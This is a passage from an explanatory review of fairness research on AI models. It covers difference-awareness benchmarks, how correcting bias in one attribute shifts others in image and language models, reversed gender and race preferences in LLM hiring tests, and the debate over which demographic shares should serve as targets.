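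They built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The correct answer treats two groups differently in half of the questions and the same in the other half. Four benchmarks are descriptive, meaning that the answers rest on facts about religious populations, the make-up of occupations, US discrimination law and grounds for asylum. One legal question is which group a synagogue may restrict its search to when hiring an executive director.

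The other four benchmarks are normative, so their answers depend on values. They cover harmful assumptions, offensive statements, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. One question is whether a Lakota tribal member or a White American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject some of these values and advise users to choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

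They use two scores. Difference awareness is the share of "different" questions on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness asks how often the model is right to distinguish between groups:

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E),

where A is the number of correct choices on the "different" questions and D + E is the number of times the model picks a group when it should have treated both the same. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 "different" questions right and wrongly picks a group in 300 of the 1,000 "same" questions. Both scores are then 0.70. Random guessing gives one third.

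Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two existing fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Among ten models, those with more general knowledge scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness. This suggests that using bigger models won't by itself improve difference awareness.

The researchers then added four published debiasing instructions to three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, and much further on the normative benchmarks. The asylum benchmark was an exception, possibly because the instructions made models less willing to deny asylum to both groups. When told to be fair, some models also changed correct factual answers to wrong ones. For example, a model that had correctly identified an occupation in which women were overrepresented would now answer that neither gender was.

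One of the instructions told the model that taking any protected characteristic into account was illegal, so a lower normative score partly shows that the model followed the instruction. The loss of factual accuracy is more worrying, because a request to avoid bias shouldn't change the model's answers about who works in an occupation. Neither result directly measures the effects of calibration or human-feedback training, since the experiment changed only the prompt. Instructions that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

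Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They have the model first decide whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, then answer the question given that decision. Across the four normative benchmarks and ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, this method produced higher difference awareness than all four other kinds of prompt in 28 of 40 comparisons.

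Because difference awareness ignores the "same" questions, a model could also raise its score by distinguishing between groups too often. Better evidence comes from switching off neurons inside the models. Switching off those that responded to the label "different" lowered difference awareness by 17% on average, and switching off those for "equal" lowered accuracy on the "same" questions by 35%. The models therefore seem to represent both principles.

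The two-step prompt doesn't remove the problem entirely. Some models made the equal-treatment mistake in the first step. Correcting that step by hand didn't always help, and sometimes made the final answers worse.

### How one correction changes another attribute

Calibrating one attribute can shift another, even when the first reaches its target exactly. Suppose 90% of the athletes a model generates are White and half of those are women, while 10% are South Asian and only a tenth of those are women. Women make up 46% of all the athletes. If calibration gives the two ethnic groups equal shares but leaves the proportion of women within each group unchanged, the women's overall share falls to 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 30%.

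The tilted distribution and a rejection filter based only on ethnicity both do this. If a fraction wᵢ of group i's outputs show women and the group's target share is tᵢ, women's new share is Σ tᵢwᵢ. A developer can calculate this share before making any correction.

Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, turned this idea into a tool called BiasConnect. It prompts an image generator for each group by name, pools the results in equal numbers and checks how the other attributes have changed. For each pair of attributes, it subtracts the second attribute's bias after balancing the first from its bias before, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible bias. A negative score means that bias in the second attribute increased. The made-up athletes above would score −0.32 for the effect of ethnicity on gender. For real athlete prompts, the researchers measured −0.40,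 largely because the generator drew most South Asian athletes as men.

These predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the observed effects of ITI-GEN, an existing correction. In a separate test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the researchers applied ITI-GEN to eight attributes, one at a time, for 26 occupations, and other attributes got worse in over 29% of cases. This figure depends heavily on how large a change counts as worse, because in a sample of a few dozen images, chance alone would move an unaffected attribute slightly away from its target about half the time.

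Correcting one attribute can also reduce bias in another. Varying librarians' clothes made their expressions more varied, with a score of 0.31. Shukla and colleagues used such links to choose which attribute to correct first. With simple prompt changes, their procedure needed an average of 2.4 corrections, compared with 3.2 for ITI-GEN, and left less bias.

Separate corrections can interfere with each other when combined. *RespoDiff* (2025) describes this for an image method with one module for gender and another for race. Combining them hurt gender balance more than racial balance, but slightly strengthening the gender module while weakening the race module brought gender balance back to near its earlier level. The same paper cites a finding that 96% of images for "a Native American person" showed men, so adding that phrase to prompts would improve racial balance but bring in almost no Native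 American women.

Some apparent spillover may be noise. In tests with several people per image, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön improved racial balance in all 30 occupations, but gender balance worsened in five. The largest change was for cleaners, whose gender split went from about 68/32 to 76/24. With samples of 150, a difference of that size could easily be chance, as they suggest.

### Spillover in language models

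In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used DPO to reduce gender bias in three language models, then tested the models for nine kinds of bias. Both the training and the test questions came from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark. Half of its questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is "unknown", and half contain enough information to identify the right person.

Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in every model, but results on the ambiguous questions were mixed. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the attributes.

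| Ambiguous questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (not used in training) | +10.8 | +19.8 | +0.6 |
| Race and ethnicity | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 |
| Disability | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | −5.6 | −2.1 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |

Results in all three models improved for race but got significantly worse for physical appearance. The declines for disability and sexual orientation were statistically significant only in Llama.

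On appearance questions with enough information, accuracy rose by 25, 20 and 9 points. Training may therefore have made the models more likely to name a person, which improves accuracy when the text supports an answer but causes mistakes when it doesn't. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the new mistakes followed stereotypes. Paraschou and colleagues have good evidence of a side effect, but it may be a loss of caution more than new prejudice against particular groups.

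Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, report broader damage. They applied four corrections to ten models, targeting gender, race, religion or profession in turn. One correction edited the weights, one added an instruction to the prompt, and two removed a bias direction from the model's internal activations, much as FairImagen does with prompts. None of the four was calibration, rejection sampling or human-feedback training.

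The score multiplies a model's coherence by how close it comes to having no preference between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. It improved significantly on the intended attribute in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments. It got significantly worse on the other attributes in 31.5% of tests.

The results look more like general damage than the trade suggested by the paper's title, in which one group gains and another loses. Corrections targeting race lowered the average score by 1.7 points for race and 3.2 for profession, while those targeting profession lowered the profession score by 3.2. Because the score includes coherence, a model that writes less coherently also appears less fair. Religion, which the researchers call the most vulnerable attribute, had only 78 test items, so its scores were bound to vary more.

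### Reversed preferences in hiring tests

A correction can also overshoot. The clearest possible examples come from hiring tests in which a model judges matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran 24,024 paired postings through each of 14 models. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points and was the only model to favour White-sounding names. Every model from 2024 or later with complete gender results either favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, or showed no gender gap.

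Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest preference for Black-sounding names, at 3.01 points. The larger Llama 3.3 70B had no significant racial preference but did favour women. Models that favoured Black-sounding names also tended to favour women, so a general push against discrimination could have caused both preferences.

Other studies also found hiring bias in favor of women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) summarizes an evaluation by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred female candidates across 70 professions. In another evaluation, JobFair, seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one of three industries, and changing the content of the résumés made little difference.

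*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* also describes a contrary result and suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job description. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues described earlier, models that had to choose a person for a role almost always picked the stereotyped option. Those prompts required a choice between groups, whereas a résumé gives the model qualifications to judge.

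These studies also don't show that bias training caused the reversal, because model generations differ in their data, size and many other respects, and nobody compared the same model before and after the training. Bias training is still a plausible cause. If raters penalized answers that disadvantaged women slightly more often than answers that disadvantaged men, human-feedback training could amplify that preference and push a model past equal treatment.

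A model can favour women in hiring and still write stories in which most lawyers are men. Correcting one bias wouldn't necessarily correct the other, and a developer who tried to fix the stories by rewarding favourable treatment of women might widen the hiring gap.

### The dispute over targets

Even when a prompt doesn't specify a group, people disagree about which shares are right, and the choice of target can reverse a result. Shukla and colleagues tested a correction that varied programmers' clothes in images from the generator Kandinsky. It scored +0.88 when the target was equal shares, but −0.79 when the target was the clothes in 48 real photographs of programmers, because most of those programmers dressed informally.

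Researchers usually aim for equal shares. Gaintseva and colleagues, for example, aimed for half women and one fifth from each of five races. The case for equal shares is strongest when a prompt asks for one unspecified person. Most engineers are men, but that doesn't determine the gender of a particular engineer, and always showing the most likely gender would leave women engineers out of the pictures. Equal shares also avoid reproducing the effects of past discrimination.

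What counts as "equal" depends on the choice of categories. FairFace has separate labels for East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people, so equal shares would make 43% of the people pictured Asian. With the four groups that Huang and colleagues use, 25% would be Asian. Equal shares may also mislead viewers who take the pictures as information about who does a job.

Using real-world demographic shares avoids that mistake and gives auditors an outside standard. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares image models with US census data. For both Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen-4 Fast, about 31% of the images would have to show a person of a different race to match the census data.

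A set of images can be consistent with real-world job shares and still fall far short of an even split. In a small test reported by *Newer Is Not Fairer*, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 drew 20 construction workers, all of them men. Men hold 96% of such jobs in the United States, and a generator that matched that share would draw 20 men in a row 44% of the time. A generator aiming for an even split would do so about once in a million attempts. The objection to matching the real-world share is that it partly reflects who could get the job, and a generator that repeats it may help preserve the imbalance.

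A US figure is also of little relevance to a user in Lagos or Osaka. Someone there who asks for a picture of a teacher probably has something closer to local shares in mind. Using local shares would also stop one country's population from becoming the standard for everyone. The case for using a place's population is stronger still when the prompt names that place. For "A person from Baltimore", Imagen-4 Fast drew far too many White people and too few Black people.

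When the prompt names no place, the service has to guess one from the user's location, which may reveal little about the user or the intended audience. Matching the local population would also mean that minorities and migrants rarely see their own groups in the pictures they receive. Raghavan instead argued from Google's worldwide audience that a prompt for football players should often produce a range of people.

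The remaining option is to let users decide, since they know better than the developer what the output is for. Shukla and colleagues let users set a target for each attribute and rank the attributes by importance. Wang and colleagues point to a simpler version in Google Translate, which offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender.

Letting users choose the target works less well when the choice affects other people. An advertiser could set a target that leaves out a minority, and the people who see the advertisement would have no say. Most users would probably never open the settings, so the developer would still have to pick a default.
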